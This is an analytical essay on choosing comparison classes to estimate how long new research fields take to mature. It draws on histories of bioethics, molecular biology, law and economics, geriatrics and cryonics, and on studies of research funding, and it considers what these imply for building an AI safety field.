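A rule for choosing fields is more reliable when people set it before they know how long each field took to mature. Ten fields can form 1,023 different classes, counting those with a single member, so a person who already knows the times can find a class to support almost any answer and then think of a reason for choosing it. The class of strategic fields has this weakness, since Snodin noticed the pattern after reading the histories. The pattern would be more convincing if it also held in fields that nobody had yet looked at.

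**Failures are eligible.** The comparison class has to consist of all attempts, including those that failed, as it did for the curriculum expert. A class of successes alone can show how long success takes, but not how likely it is.

A comparison must use the same starting event and the same outcome for every field. Timing one field from its first experiment to its first journal and another from its first grant to a working product gives durations that can't be compared.

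Snodin and Kinniment's collection does fairly well. It includes two unsuccessful fields and uses one definition of establishment, although the events used to date it vary. Its preference for large fields is a weakness, because nobody can know at the start how large a field will become.

A popular argument about AI risk relies on much worse comparisons. The investor Marc Andreessen and the AI researcher Yann LeCun have argued that people usually exaggerate the dangers of new technologies, so they are probably exaggerating the dangers of AI. In a public debate, LeCun cited Socrates' fear that writing would ruin people's memories, the Catholic Church's opposition to the printing press, and the belief that train passengers could not breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. He also pointed to a website that collects old newspaper predictions of this kind.

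A critic objected that every technology in the argument had turned out to be safe. Airships, some pesticides and certain food additives also attracted warnings, and those warnings were right. The comparison class is therefore "feared technologies that turned out safe", and putting AI in it requires already knowing that AI is safe.

The class also fails the other tests. Its members were chosen because they turned out to be safe, which excluded harmful technologies, and no date was set for judging safety. Engines often caught fire before engineers learned to contain the flames, so whether the early warnings count as mistaken depends on the year one checks. A fair version would begin with warnings, perhaps every one that a set of newspapers printed in certain years, and follow each technology for the same length of time. The result could still favour LeCun and Andreessen, since nobody has shown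 that most such fears were justified. A list of asbestos, leaded petrol and thalidomide would be just as useless for proving the opposite, because its members would also be chosen by outcome.

A class that passes all four tests is fair, but it may not be relevant. British road projects could easily pass them and still be a poor guide to research.

### How much the choice can matter

The table shows how far a biased choice of fields could move the estimate. It splits the eight successful technology fields into the fastest four and the slowest four, then applies each group's median to a field that began in 2010.

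| Fields | Years to establishment | Median | Mean | A field begun in 2010 reaches the median in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest four | 5, 16, 16, 17 | 16 | 13.5 | 2026 |
| Slowest four | 19, 26, 26, 63 | 26 | 33.5 | 2036 |
| All eight | All of the above | 18 | 23.5 | 2028 |

The means differ by 20 years, which is also the gap between Patel's date of 2030 for AI that matches the best experts and the expert panel's median of 2050 for AGI. Nobody could defend these two classes, because they are defined by what the forecaster wants to know. They show the largest effect that choosing four of the eight could have on the mean. But someone with a result in mind could get quite close to these extremes with a less obvious choice.

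Even an honest choice of fields can produce a large gap by accident. Clean meat took so long that any division of the eight fields into two groups of four gives its group the higher mean, by at least three years. Across random divisions, the gap averages about 11 years. So almost any feature that clean meat shares with three other fields will seem to slow research down. For example, a comparison of fields about food and biology with fields about physics and computing might show a ten-year gap only because clean meat is in the first group.

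Medians are steadier than means. Leaving out clean meat reduces the mean of the successes from 23.5 years to 17.9, but the median only from 18 to 17. Leaving out genetic circuits, the fastest field, raises the median to 19. A forecaster with so few cases should probably quote the median, show how it changes when each field is removed in turn, and distrust any comparison between classes that depends on one field.

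### Combining several classes

When several reference classes seem reasonable, a forecaster can use them all and give each a weight. Tom Davidson did this in a 2021 Open Philanthropy report on AI timelines. Because nobody had built AGI, Davidson used classes of other developments, such as ambitious technologies that scientists were seriously trying to build, to judge how likely success would have seemed at the outset. The report also combined different models and gave less weight to those under which AGI should probably have arrived already.

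That last step matters for research fields too. Suppose a forecaster thinks a new field is equally likely to resemble the fastest four fields or the slowest four. Both classes fail the tests, but they make the arithmetic easy. The new field is now 12 years old and has five years left. Three of the fast fields were still unestablished at age 12, and all three succeeded by year 17. None of the slow fields did. Averaging 100% and 0% gives the new field a 50% chance of succeeding in time.

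But 50% is too high, because the field's age is itself evidence. One of the fast fields was already established at 12, and none of the slow ones were, so a field that is still waiting is a little more likely to be slow. If w₁ and w₂ are the original weights, and S₁ and S₂ are the shares of each class still unestablished at a given age, the chance that a field aged a becomes established within T years is

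1 − [w₁S₁(a + T) + w₂S₂(a + T)] / [w₁S₁(a) + w₂S₂(a)]

With equal weights, this is 1 − (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1), or 43%. Pooling the eight fields gives the same answer.

The formula updates the weights, but the forecaster has to choose the starting weights. Someone who began with 80% on the fast class would end with 75%, and someone who began with 20% would end with 16%. The forecaster also has to choose which classes to include, and a class left out at the start gets no weight, however well it would have predicted. If classes overlap, the same evidence can be counted more than once. For example, if clean meat belongs to three classes, one doctor's experiments in the 1950s count three times.

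Evidence can correct poor weights, but only slowly while the field has neither succeeded nor failed. In this example, 12 years of waiting lowered the weight on the fast class only from 50% to 43%. Two forecasters who start far apart will still be far apart after watching the same field for a decade, so they should state their weights and show how the answer changes with other people's weights.

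## Fields built on purpose and fields that grew unplanned

One natural way to choose comparison fields is by whether anyone set out to create them. A planned field is one that identifiable people tried to create through a programme, such as opening a research centre, training newcomers and finding them university posts. An unplanned field forms as researchers pursue a problem, without anyone first deciding to create a field. If planned fields mature faster, 30 to 40 years may be too long an estimate for a field whose supporters are building it deliberately.

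People can in principle tell at the start whether a field is being built on purpose, because a plan comes before its results, but historians mostly apply the label decades later, when they know how the field turned out.

Whether a field was well funded is a separate question from whether anyone planned it. The historian Robert Kohler (1976) reports in *The Management of Science* that the Rockefeller charities spent $45 million on the natural and medical sciences between 1913 and 1933, nearly all of it on buildings and endowments. The Rockefeller Foundation's trustees disliked planning and were afraid of seeming to dictate the course of research. Their money helped whole science departments grow, but nobody was using it to create a particular field. Advocates of cryonics, by contrast, knew exactly what they wanted to build but had little money.

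### Bioethics and the vacuum left by doctors

Until the 1960s, Americans mostly left medical ethics to doctors. Then heart transplants and other new treatments, along with scandals over medical research, raised questions that doctors generally did not want to spend time on, so theologians and philosophers took them up. In 1969 Daniel Callahan and Willard Gaylin founded the Hastings Center, the first major institute for the subject. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation paid for a second, the Kennedy Institute of Ethics at Georgetown University.

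Bioethics was built on purpose, using the usual methods of field-building. According to Muehlhauser, the Hastings Center hired researchers, ran workshops, took in visiting scholars and started what soon became the leading journal. The Kennedy Institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. The field's success still surprised its planners. Callahan later recalled that they had expected the Hastings Center to have a staff of four or five at most.

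Medical school requirements are the clearest measure of their success. In a 1972 survey of 102 American medical schools, none of the 94 that replied required a course in medical ethics, and 15 taught no medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools required a course in the first two years. This change happened within 15 years of the Hastings Center's founding.

Robert Baker, a historian of medical ethics whom Muehlhauser quotes at length, gives a rival account that starts with the doctors. From 1903 until the 1970s, the American Medical Association left each doctor to interpret its ethical principles privately. It therefore could not speak for the profession on moral questions, and courts, officials and the public had to look elsewhere for guidance. Baker compares this to the American ban on alcohol, which left a gap in the market that cola makers filled.

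Europe provides a rough test. European doctors faced the same new treatments and dilemmas, but their medical societies kept control of medical ethics, and bioethicists remained second-rank authorities. The Royal Dutch Medical Association, for example, negotiated the practice of euthanasia with the legal authorities without giving bioethicists a major role in the decisions. This suggests that conditions in America mattered a great deal. The comparison would be evidence against the importance of planning only if Europeans had tried just as hard to build the field.

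The two accounts are compatible. The doctors' absence created the demand for a textbook, which had no market until medical schools began requiring ethics courses. By then the planners had one ready, *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, written by early recruits to the Kennedy Institute.

Hospital ethics committees show how quickly the demand could grow once the government was involved. Baker reports that only 4.3% of larger hospitals had such a committee in 1983. A presidential commission then encouraged hospitals to set them up and published a model law for doing so. By 1985 the share was 60%. The centres had spent more than a decade preparing for this kind of work, but they could not have produced that jump by themselves.

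### Law and economics, and neoliberalism

Law and economics, which uses economic theory to analyse legal rules, existed for much longer before its best-known planners arrived. It began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. The most energetic planner was Henry Manne, a legal scholar who raised money to teach law professors economics in seminars lasting several weeks. He also founded the first law school centre for the subject and ran a training programme for judges. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one of his seminars. His fellowships supported 33 economics students through law school, and 16 of them went on to academic posts.

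The John M. Olin Foundation, a conservative charity, followed Manne's example in the early 1980s by paying for programmes at elite law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools felt pressure to keep up, and eight more opened Olin programmes between 1986 and 1989.

These plans spread a method that was already producing results. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, remembered articles that took four days from first idea to acceptance by a major law review. Few subjects offer so many easy discoveries. Seminars can teach a method that works, but it's much less clear that a seminar programme would have helped before anyone had found such a method.

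The field took about 44 years if one counts from Chicago in about 1945 to the spread of the Olin programmes by 1989, and about seven if one counts from Olin's first law school programmes. Both figures are correct, but the first includes decades scholars spent working out the ideas, and the second leaves out nearly all of the research.

Even the early work at Chicago was partly planned. Aaron Director, one of the founders of law and economics, came there with money that the economist Friedrich Hayek had arranged as part of a larger effort to revive free-market ideas when governments increasingly favoured economic planning. Twenty-six thinkers had met in 1938 to discuss a book by the journalist Walter Lippmann, and one of them coined the word "neoliberalism" for their project. The war interrupted their work, and in 1947 Hayek founded the Mont Pèlerin Society to continue it.

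Under Hayek's unusually explicit programme, members were to spend decades winning over academics, journalists and think-tank analysts instead of pursuing quick political victories. For most of the next 30 years they had little influence on policy in America or Britain. Then in the 1970s high inflation coincided with economic stagnation, the international system of fixed exchange rates collapsed, and many people concluded that the prevailing school of economics had failed. Neoliberals had an alternative ready, and by 1980 their ideas dominated economic policy in both countries.

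The 42 years from the meeting to that victory therefore partly reflect when the crisis came. If it had come in 1955, the same people with the same plan might have needed only 17 years, or they might have been unprepared and missed their chance. Muehlhauser also thinks the usual story understates luck and, above all, the support of big business, which stood to gain from neoliberal policies. But the 2008 financial crisis did not end neoliberalism's influence, which Muehlhauser attributes to the lack of a rival system ready to replace it. If that is right, the long preparation was necessary but not enough.

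### Molecular biology as the hard case

Molecular biology explains living things through the structure of large molecules such as proteins and DNA. Donors often treat it as the model of a planned field. *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology*, an article from the American donor association Philanthropy Roundtable, credits the foundation with "almost singlehandedly rooting this new field of science". The Rockefeller Archive Center says more cautiously that the foundation's support enabled the field to emerge. That support came through an experimental biology programme that the mathematician Warren Weaver ran from 1933 to 1951. Weaver named the field in 1938.

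Historians disagree about how much of this credit the foundation deserves. In *The Molecular Vision of Life*, Kay (1993) studied the foundation and one of its main beneficiaries, the California Institute of Technology. Kay argues that the architects of molecular biology laid the groundwork for genetic engineering in these early decades, and that the scientists and their sponsors steered the field's development.

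Pnina Abir-Am had challenged this kind of account in 1982, and four other historians wrote replies. García Deister summarises the dispute in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (2011). Abir-Am accepts that the foundation was one of the steadiest sources of money while biology was changing between 1930 and 1960, and that it sped up the use of molecular methods. But that does not mean the foundation created the discipline that emerged in the 1960s, by which time war and government funding had transformed science.

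Kohler's work in the foundation's archives supports parts of both views. Weaver seems to have funded work that was already under way. His idea of applying physics and chemistry to biology was "nothing novel", since geneticists, embryologists and physicists were already promoting it. He looked for subjects with some past success and obvious promise, where a modest grant would soon produce results. By the end of 1934 he had chosen 39 projects, and a typical grant was about $6,700 a year for three years.

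But Weaver also changed what some scientists did. He gave most of his biochemistry grants to people from outside biochemistry, including physicists and organic chemists, and passed over most of the discipline's senior figures. By the late 1930s, a new generation of biochemists could use radioactive tracers and the ultracentrifuge, a machine that separates large molecules by spinning them very fast. Weaver judged in 1936 that much of the money had only increased the quantity of research, but that some lines of work would not have existed without it.

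In 1938 Weaver called biophysics an "orphan subject", because able young physicists saw little chance of a permanent job in it. He knew that building it into a field would have required professorships, laboratories and systematic recruitment, but the foundation was unwilling to take that on. Kohler concludes that Weaver aimed to bring physical techniques into biology, "not to develop disciplines as such".

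A popular argument for giving the foundation more credit relies on Nobel Prizes. *A Report on Scientific Branch-Creation* counts 18 prizewinners in molecular biology between 1954 and 1965, of whom 15 had received Rockefeller money, on average more than 19 years before their prizes. This is impressive evidence that Weaver's staff could recognise talent early, but weaker evidence that they made the field, because it leaves out how many other scientists they supported. If the foundation had funded 80% of the promising laboratories in these subjects, one would expect about 14 of the 18 winners to have received its money even if its choices and funding made no difference. At 20%, one would expect about four. Kohler describes the large foundations as the most important patrons of American academic science before the war, so the true share may have been high.

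Weaver seems to have planned a programme of research rather than a field. By the strict definition, molecular biology was therefore an unplanned field, though it received much planned help. Someone who thinks training a generation of researchers in new methods counts as creating a field could reasonably call it planned.

Molecular biology's dates are just as hard to settle. Olby (1990), in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, distinguishes the broad molecular biology of the 1930s, when researchers thought genes were made of protein, from the narrower subject that grew up around DNA after 1953. Olby doubts that even the later one was fully a discipline, because it had no societies or international congresses of its own. Its main journal, founded in 1959, was a publisher's idea. Rheinberger (2012), in *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology*, says it became established as a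 discipline in the 1950s and early 1960s. European governments began planning for it around 1960, so some of the field was built deliberately, but much of that work came after the main discoveries had started.

Molecular biology took about 27 years to form, from 1933 to roughly 1960, if Weaver's programme created it, but perhaps ten if it formed after the war without anyone planning it.

### What the label does to the timescale

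The four cases give these times if molecular biology counts as planned.

| Field or movement | Counted from | Counted to | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioethics | Hastings Center, 1969 | 84% of medical schools require a course, 1984 | 15 |
| Molecular biology | Weaver's programme, 1933 | Established discipline, about 1960 | 27 |
| Neoliberalism | First meeting, 1938 | Dominance in economic policy, 1980 | 42 |
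| Law and economics | Chicago, about 1945 | Programmes at leading law schools, 1989 | 44 |

These outcomes differ too much for their times to form a fair comparison class, and neoliberalism was more a political movement than a research field. But the list still shows how much the median time for planned fields depends on whether Weaver planned molecular biology and when law and economics became a planned field. The next table gives the median under each combination of these two historical judgements.

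| Treatment of law and economics | Median if molecular biology was planned | Median if it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Counted from Chicago, about 1945 | 34.5 years | 42 years |
| Counted from Olin's programmes, about 1982 | 21 years | 15 years |
| Left out as unplanned | 27 years | 28.5 years |

Defensible readings of the same four histories can therefore support either "planned fields take about 15 years" or "planned fields take about 42 years". Removing molecular biology, Weaver's case, raises the median by 7.5 years in the first row but lowers it by six in the second. Kay and Abir-Am disagree about credit, but anyone who wants a timescale for planned fields has to take a side in their dispute.

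### How people remember plans

The contrast between planned and unplanned fields is also subject to survivorship bias. Founders and funders remember the plan behind a field that succeeded. A planned field that fails either disappears from the record or is remembered as a fad, and people forget that its founders had a serious programme.

Weaver's programme shows how this can happen even within a single success. His first detailed proposal, in the autumn of 1932, covered much of natural science, including the earth and atmosphere, quantitative psychology and the theory of probability. The foundation's president cut most of it during the Depression, and the trustees ended the work on earth science in 1934. That year Weaver was still promising the trustees a "new science of Man" that might one day be used to breed superior people and make human behaviour rational. Early enthusiasm for hormone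 treatments faded, and in 1937 the research on hormones and sex moved to another division. The remaining work mostly applied physics and chemistry to cells and genes. Weaver coined the term "molecular biology" in 1938.

Judged section by section, the 1932 proposal led to several failures and one great success. Later accounts mostly describe the success, as though it had been the plan from the beginning. Olby reports Edward Yoxen's suggestion that, similarly, Erwin Schrödinger's book *What is Life?* (1944) became a founding text of molecular biology only in retrospect. The book's remarks on a hereditary code, which later readers found prophetic, were quite brief.

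Eric Drexler proposed molecular nanotechnology in the 1980s and spent decades promoting it. The American government later set up a large nanotechnology programme, but it mostly left Drexler out and supported chemistry and materials science, which make up most of what people now call nanotechnology. As with Weaver and molecular biology, a name that one person had promoted became attached to a field that differed from the original vision. Yet people remember Weaver as the founder of a field, while some scientists placed Drexler on the lunatic fringe. Part of this difference is justified, because Weaver had funded many of the people who made the later discoveries. Still, a count of successful and failed plans depends on whether one follows the name, the people or the ideas.

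A hypothetical example shows how large the bias could be. Suppose people try to start 100 fields, 50 with a plan and 50 without, and ten in each group succeed, a true success rate of 20%. Historians record all the successes but only ten of the 40 failures in each group, so both rates appear to be 50%. Now suppose historians misclassify four of the unplanned successes as planned, because a funder or founder later claimed the credit, and five of the recorded failed plans as unplanned fads. The apparent success rate is then 14 out of 19 (74%) for planned fields and 6 out of 21 (29%) for unplanned ones. Planning appears to make success about two and a half times as likely, even though it made no difference.

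Failed plans sometimes appear in the histories of movements that later succeeded. The first conservative public-interest law firms in America achieved little. They organised themselves by region and relied on local businessmen, who dropped their free-market principles whenever state intervention suited them. In 1980 Michael Horowitz diagnosed the firms' mistakes in a report for one of the movement's funders, and several foundations changed their strategy. The episode is well documented because the second attempt worked. If the donors had given up, few people would have had a reason to write about it.

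Anyone compiling a list of attempts to start fields could take the plans from documents written before the result was known, so that no plan could be added after a field had succeeded. The list could draw on the dated proposals in foundations' archives, including those the foundations turned down.

### What optimists and pessimists about AI safety can conclude

A few determined people with a programme took bioethics from the margins into most medical schools in 15 years, so a new field does not always need 30 years. This is much weaker evidence that a deliberately built AI safety field would rise as quickly. Bioethics is the fastest planned case in the set, unless law and economics is counted from Olin's programmes, and doctors had left the subject unclaimed. An optimist would need to show that officials and companies will turn to AI safety researchers for guidance, and not to an established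 profession that already claims the subject.

A rise like that would also not show whether the field had solved its problem, since a medical school can require an ethics course while its teachers disagree about most of the answers.

The history of law and economics supports a narrower argument for optimism. Once a useful method exists, planners can spread it through a profession in well under a decade by training people and paying leading institutions to adopt it first. Such rapid adoption could matter a great deal for AI safety if researchers find techniques that work, but this example can't be used to estimate how long finding them will take.

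Even with a clear strategy and rich supporters, Hayek's movement needed 42 years and an economic crisis to gain control of national policy. This gives a pessimist only limited support, because Hayek chose a slow strategy on purpose and controlling national policy is much harder than establishing a field. The Mont Pèlerin Society was holding the movement together within nine years of the first meeting, despite a world war. The history also cannot show that the plan was slower than having no plan, since nobody knows when, or whether, free-market ideas would have returned without it.

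The planned fields that stalled give the pessimist a better argument. Supporters of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology had leaders, organisations and decades of commitment, so a plan does not guarantee success. A plan might even do harm. Both groups sought public support before they had much technical work to show, and both disparaged the scientists whose help they most needed. According to one cryonicist's account, which may be biased, researchers who study the effects of cold on living tissue changed their society's rules to keep cryonicists out and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Still, these quarrels may have mattered less than doubts about whether the technologies could work.

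## Funded fields and grassroots fields

Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology had plans and devoted supporters but never much money. An optimist could argue that lack of money held them back, and that a well-funded field will mature sooner. One way to check would be to compare funded fields, which grew early on with money from foundations or governments, with grassroots fields, which at first relied on volunteers and many small donors.

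Directly comparing funded fields with grassroots fields would be misleading, because funders prefer fields that already look promising. Suppose there are 100 young fields, 40 of them promising. Half of the promising fields and a tenth of the other 60 will grow, whether or not anyone funds them. Funders can partly tell which fields are promising, so they back 30 of the promising fields and 10 of the others.

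| | Funded | Of which grew | Not funded | Of which grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promising | 30 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Unpromising | 10 | 1 | 50 | 5 |
| All | 40 | 16 (40%) | 60 | 10 (17%) |

The funded fields are more than twice as likely to grow as the grassroots fields, although the money made no difference. Foundations also have little reason to publicise failed programmes, which makes funding look even more effective.

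### Money before and after a breakthrough

Quantum computing is weaker evidence for the value of government funding than its rapid growth suggests. It went from marginal in 1993 to established in 1996, the year of the first public American call for research proposals, but by then the field was more than a decade old. The physicist Richard Feynman drew some interest when he spoke about quantum computers at a conference in the 1980s, but the field stayed small until Shor's algorithm gave governments a reason to worry about their codes. Experimenters were also making faster progress than expected on quantum logic gates, the basic components of a quantum computer.

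A history that began in 1996 would show funding followed by growth, and would leave out the years of slow work that began with Feynman and the discovery that attracted the funding. The money surely helped the field grow after that, but it can't explain the discovery. The dating is also somewhat circular, because Snodin and Kinniment treated the government's interest as the sign that the field was established.

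Snodin describes how a false report of controlled fusion in 1951 led several countries to assume that a race had begun and rapidly expand their fusion research. This is closer to a fair test of what money does, because the funding did not depend on a real result, although governments already had high hopes for fusion after the rapid development of nuclear fission. Fusion became an established field within a few years, so money may have greatly sped up the creation of the field while leaving working fusion power far away.

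During the decade when RNA vaccine research stalled, many people thought it was not worth funding, particularly because DNA-based treatments looked more promising. Someone could cite the field's recovery as evidence that a field can survive without much money, but it is equally possible that more money would have saved years.

### What the ten technology fields rule out

All ten fields Snodin and Kinniment studied had risk-tolerant funding, and the two that never became established had it for a decade or more. So ten years of such funding does not guarantee that a field becomes established. This does not show that funding makes no difference, because the sample has no unfunded fields for comparison.

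The measure is also binary, with a threshold of $1 million a year. A field with $1.5 million a year gets the same score as one with $150 million, so the data cannot show whether the two failures would have succeeded with a much larger budget.

For seven of the eight successes, risk-tolerant funding first appeared between the field's origin and its establishment, which is slight evidence that funding helped. When Snodin used the 29 factors to predict the year of establishment, funding received a positive weight for most intervals of up to ten years. But funding tended to appear alongside a network of researchers in regular contact and a sense that progress was possible, with correlations of roughly 0.8 among the three. Perhaps funders created the networks and the optimism, or perhaps optimistic researchers with good contacts were better at raising money. Funding also came before practical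 designs and prototypes in some fields and after them in others. Snodin treats the statistical results as very weak evidence, which seems right for eight successes and 29 factors.

### Foundations that joined existing fields

American geriatrics had a much larger patron. In the early 1980s the specialty was still small relative to the number of Americans who would soon be old, and the John A. Hartford Foundation gave up most of its other work to expand it. The foundation paid for research centres, doctoral students, new courses, and training for doctors, nurses and social workers. It also worked with its grantees to get questions about geriatrics into medical licensing exams, so that medical schools had a reason to teach the subject.

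By 2012 the Hartford Foundation had made 560 grants, averaging about $800,000 each. Muehlhauser reports that many worked well, some were disappointing, and it is hard to judge how efficiently the foundation spent its money. He is confident that it sped the field up, but nobody has estimated by how many years. The ageing population would have created some demand anyway, and the Veterans Administration, which provides medical care to former soldiers, may have done even more for the field than Hartford did.

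A field's budget is a poor guide to how fast it matures. Philanthropists and other early funders spent something like $10 million to $20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s, far less than Hartford's $451 million even after adjusting for inflation. Yet bioethics took over the teaching of medical ethics within 15 years. Muehlhauser thinks its funders did the obvious things and got lucky.

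A better sample would include programmes that disappointed their funders. One candidate is the Hewlett Foundation's work on conflict resolution (the study and practice of settling disputes through negotiation and mediation), because the foundation stopped funding it after about twenty years. But the foundation does not describe the programme as a disappointment. It shifted its grants in 1992 towards building consensus on public policy and preventing conflicts abroad, and ended them in 2004, "having significantly advanced the techniques" for solving social problems. Its history of the programme (Hewlett Foundation, 2005) is subtitled *Twenty Years of Field-Building*.

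Neither a foundation's account of its own work nor its departure is strong evidence of whether the work succeeded. Some practitioners have complained that people in a dispute rarely choose mediation unless pushed, and that activists and officials distrust it. If so, the field acquired an institutional base without much demand for its services. Hewlett also did not start the field. According to *The Conflict Resolution Field*, the University of Michigan had a journal on the subject by 1957 and a research centre by 1959, some 25 years before Hewlett's programme. As with geriatrics, the case is evidence of how a patron can enlarge an existing field, but it is little help in estimating how quickly one could create a field from nothing.

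The clearest way to find out whether a field is established is to see what happens when its largest funder leaves. Hewlett prepared to leave in its later programme on cybersecurity policy. According to the Hewlett Foundation's *Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation Executive Summary* (2024), the programme began with one-time university grants of $15 million each, including one to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and later helped its grantees raise money elsewhere before a "long-planned exit". In ten years, someone could count how many of the centres are still open and working on the subject. If foundations did this routinely for all their programmes, including unsuccessful ones, historians would have the record of failures that they now lack.

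### Movements with many small donors

Environmentalism grew faster than most of the funded fields. It barely featured in American politics in 1960. When Gallup asked which problems the government should give more attention, the share choosing air and water pollution rose from 17% in 1965 to 53% in 1970. The movement had two full-time lobbyists in 1969 and 40 by 1975. The Sierra Club, one of the largest environmental groups, had 16,500 members in 1960 and 246,000 in 1985.

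Major philanthropists did little for most of the roughly 12,000 local events of the first Earth Day in 1970, and the largest environmental groups came to rely mainly on individuals and small donors. But foundations had provided seed money to almost every environmental organisation founded in the 1960s and early 1970s, and several depended on it until they had to find other supporters. A researcher would therefore class environmentalism as funded or grassroots depending on whether they looked at its first grants or its total income.

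Luck also helped the environmental movement, which gained one of its best tools without any strategy or donor behind it. In 1968 Senator Henry Jackson came up with a bill that required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects. The main environmental groups had almost nothing to do with it and did not think it very important when it passed. They noticed only later that they could sue agencies whose studies were missing or inadequate, and judges then interpreted the law's vague wording broadly.

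Animal advocacy shows how slow a grassroots movement can be. A society against cruelty to animals began in Liverpool in 1809 and soon collapsed. Another, founded in London in 1824, became the RSPCA and inspired similar groups in other countries. The movement declined in the first half of the twentieth century, did not recover until after 1950, and attracted large donors only recently.

Yet some of its later successes were very fast. In the 1990s campaigners won commitments from McDonald's, and other fast-food companies followed. A 1996 survey of slaughterhouses led to stricter inspections. A plant would fail if more than 1% of its cattle were still conscious when workers hoisted them, and companies such as McDonald's would stop buying from plants that failed. Muehlhauser reports that within about a year, most slaughterhouses went from frequently stunning animals incorrectly to complying with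 the rule.

Animal advocacy took some 170 years, counted from 1824, to win those commitments, but once it had persuaded a few large buyers, an industry changed in about a year. Neither figure measures how long a field takes to become established, in the sense used for research fields. Environmentalism and animal advocacy are mainly political and social movements, and they show how quickly public concern can turn into laws and company policies.

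### Why cryonics and nanotechnology stayed small

Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology don't fit well as the grassroots failures that would complete the comparison. Philanthropists largely sustained both fields, and nanotechnology, under its later name of atomically precise manufacturing, met Snodin and Kinniment's funding threshold for at least a decade. Both fields had small budgets, but few of their problems obviously resulted from relying on small donors. Cryonics companies had preserved only about 250 people in some fifty years.

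One explanation is their quarrels with scientists in neighbouring fields, who resented that unproven ideas got more attention than their own research. Some of these scientists also wrongly believed that the publicity had brought in large sums of money. By one cryonicist's account, specialists in low-temperature biology urged California's funeral regulator to investigate cryonicists and shut them down, and repeatedly called them frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue.

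The simpler explanation is that most scientists did not think the technologies would work. Nobody knows how to revive a frozen person, and nobody has built Drexler's molecular assemblers. Weak feasibility can explain the lack of prototypes and funding, and much of the hostility. The American nanotechnology programme's preference for chemistry and materials science fits this explanation, because that work was more likely to produce results. But Drexler's critics had publicly attacked his ideas, so hostility may also have affected that choice.

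Weak feasibility seems likely to be the larger cause. More tactful supporters might have won a few more allies, but they would still have had no working device to show them. The two causes can also reinforce each other, if hostility keeps away the scientists who could have tested whether the idea works. Because both cases share both problems, they can't show how much each one mattered. For that, a historian would need fields with equally doubtful technologies but friendly relations with neighbouring fields, and fields with sound technologies whose founders antagonised theirs.

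### How much money it takes to move scientists

Fusion research got money by accident, because of the false report. Economists look for less dramatic accidents of this kind to separate the effect of funding from how promising the funded work was.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sometimes set aside $2 million to $3 million for research on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019), the economist Kyle Myers describes comparing scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget constraints. As he explains in the appendix to his full study, panels organised by area of science judge the proposals, which then compete for money within institutes organised mostly by disease. The chances of equally good proposals can therefore differ because some institutes have less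 to spend.

The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the chosen topic. Both effects faded after four to five years.

Myers also used scientists' decisions about which competitions to enter to estimate how much money it would take to change their research direction. To change what they study by 30%, a common shift in his data, scientists would have to expect roughly $4 million, which is more than the NIH awards through any of its common grants. An earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that even a fairly small change required four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year, which implies usual funding of about $330,000 a year.

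Scientists' familiarity with a topic affected whether they applied for targeted grants much more than money did. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being among the 1% of scientists whose past work was most similar to the topic had about 100 times as much effect on whether they applied as being at the 80th percentile of similarity. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, found that the extra cost of getting scientists to switch topics may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue these grants.

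British evidence also suggests that the effect is temporary. Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, studied 10,475 grant recipients, matching those funded to work on themes chosen by the funder with those funded for their own ideas. The first group changed their research more, but both groups tended to drift back to their old interests when the funding ended.

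Other studies disagree about whether targeted grants move scientists more than open ones. RoRI's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, which covered Norway and Switzerland, found no clear evidence that they do. Papers that credited a targeted grant were on a more distinctive set of topics, but the rest of the recipients' work shifted much less, as one would expect if scientists added a side project and otherwise carried on as before. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) found that funded scientists in American energy research moved towards the topic of their grant more than similar scientists without one. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, an agency that explicitly tries to bring new people into clean energy, and smaller for general calls.

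How a programme recruits may explain some of this disagreement. But Popp and colleagues compared funded scientists with matched ones, and matching cannot fully account for people's plans, since someone who applies for a clean energy grant may already have decided to move into that field. Myers compared applicants with one another, which deals with this problem better.

Moving scientists into a new field could also make their work worse. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026), a study of biomedical publications, concludes that shifts away from familiar areas could produce less influential research, and so supports funding people who already work on a topic. That advice would have been sensible for geriatrics in 1983, but it is less helpful for a field with a dozen members, which can only grow by recruiting people who do not yet work on its topic.

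### Training new scientists

A new field could instead recruit people before they have specialised. Dugoua, Gerarden and colleagues (2025), in *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists?*, studied whether money from the US Department of Energy (DOE) leads more doctoral students to write about energy. Each year the department requests funding for each technology, and Congress often gives a different amount. In 2011, for instance, Congress paid for a fossil fuel programme that the department had not requested. Dugoua and colleagues used the department's requests and which party held power to predict what Congress would give, then used the difference between actual and predicted funding to estimate the funding's effect.

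Their preliminary estimate of the elasticity is 0.2 to 0.4, meaning that a 1% increase in accumulated funding raises the number of energy dissertations by 0.2% to 0.4%. If that held for larger changes, doubling accumulated funding would produce 15% to 32% more dissertations (2^0.2 is 1.15 and 2^0.4 is 1.32). They estimate that each extra dissertation costs $3 million to $6 million.

This cost may not apply to a small field. With a constant elasticity β, total funding A and D dissertations, one more dissertation costs about

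A / (β × D)

The cost of an extra dissertation is therefore the average funding per dissertation divided by the elasticity. The estimates for energy imply an average of about $1.2 million. In a field that needed no reactors or wind tunnels and averaged $300,000 per dissertation, an extra one would cost $750,000 to $1.5 million if the same elasticity applied. Another $10 million a year would then produce roughly 7 to 13 more dissertations a year.

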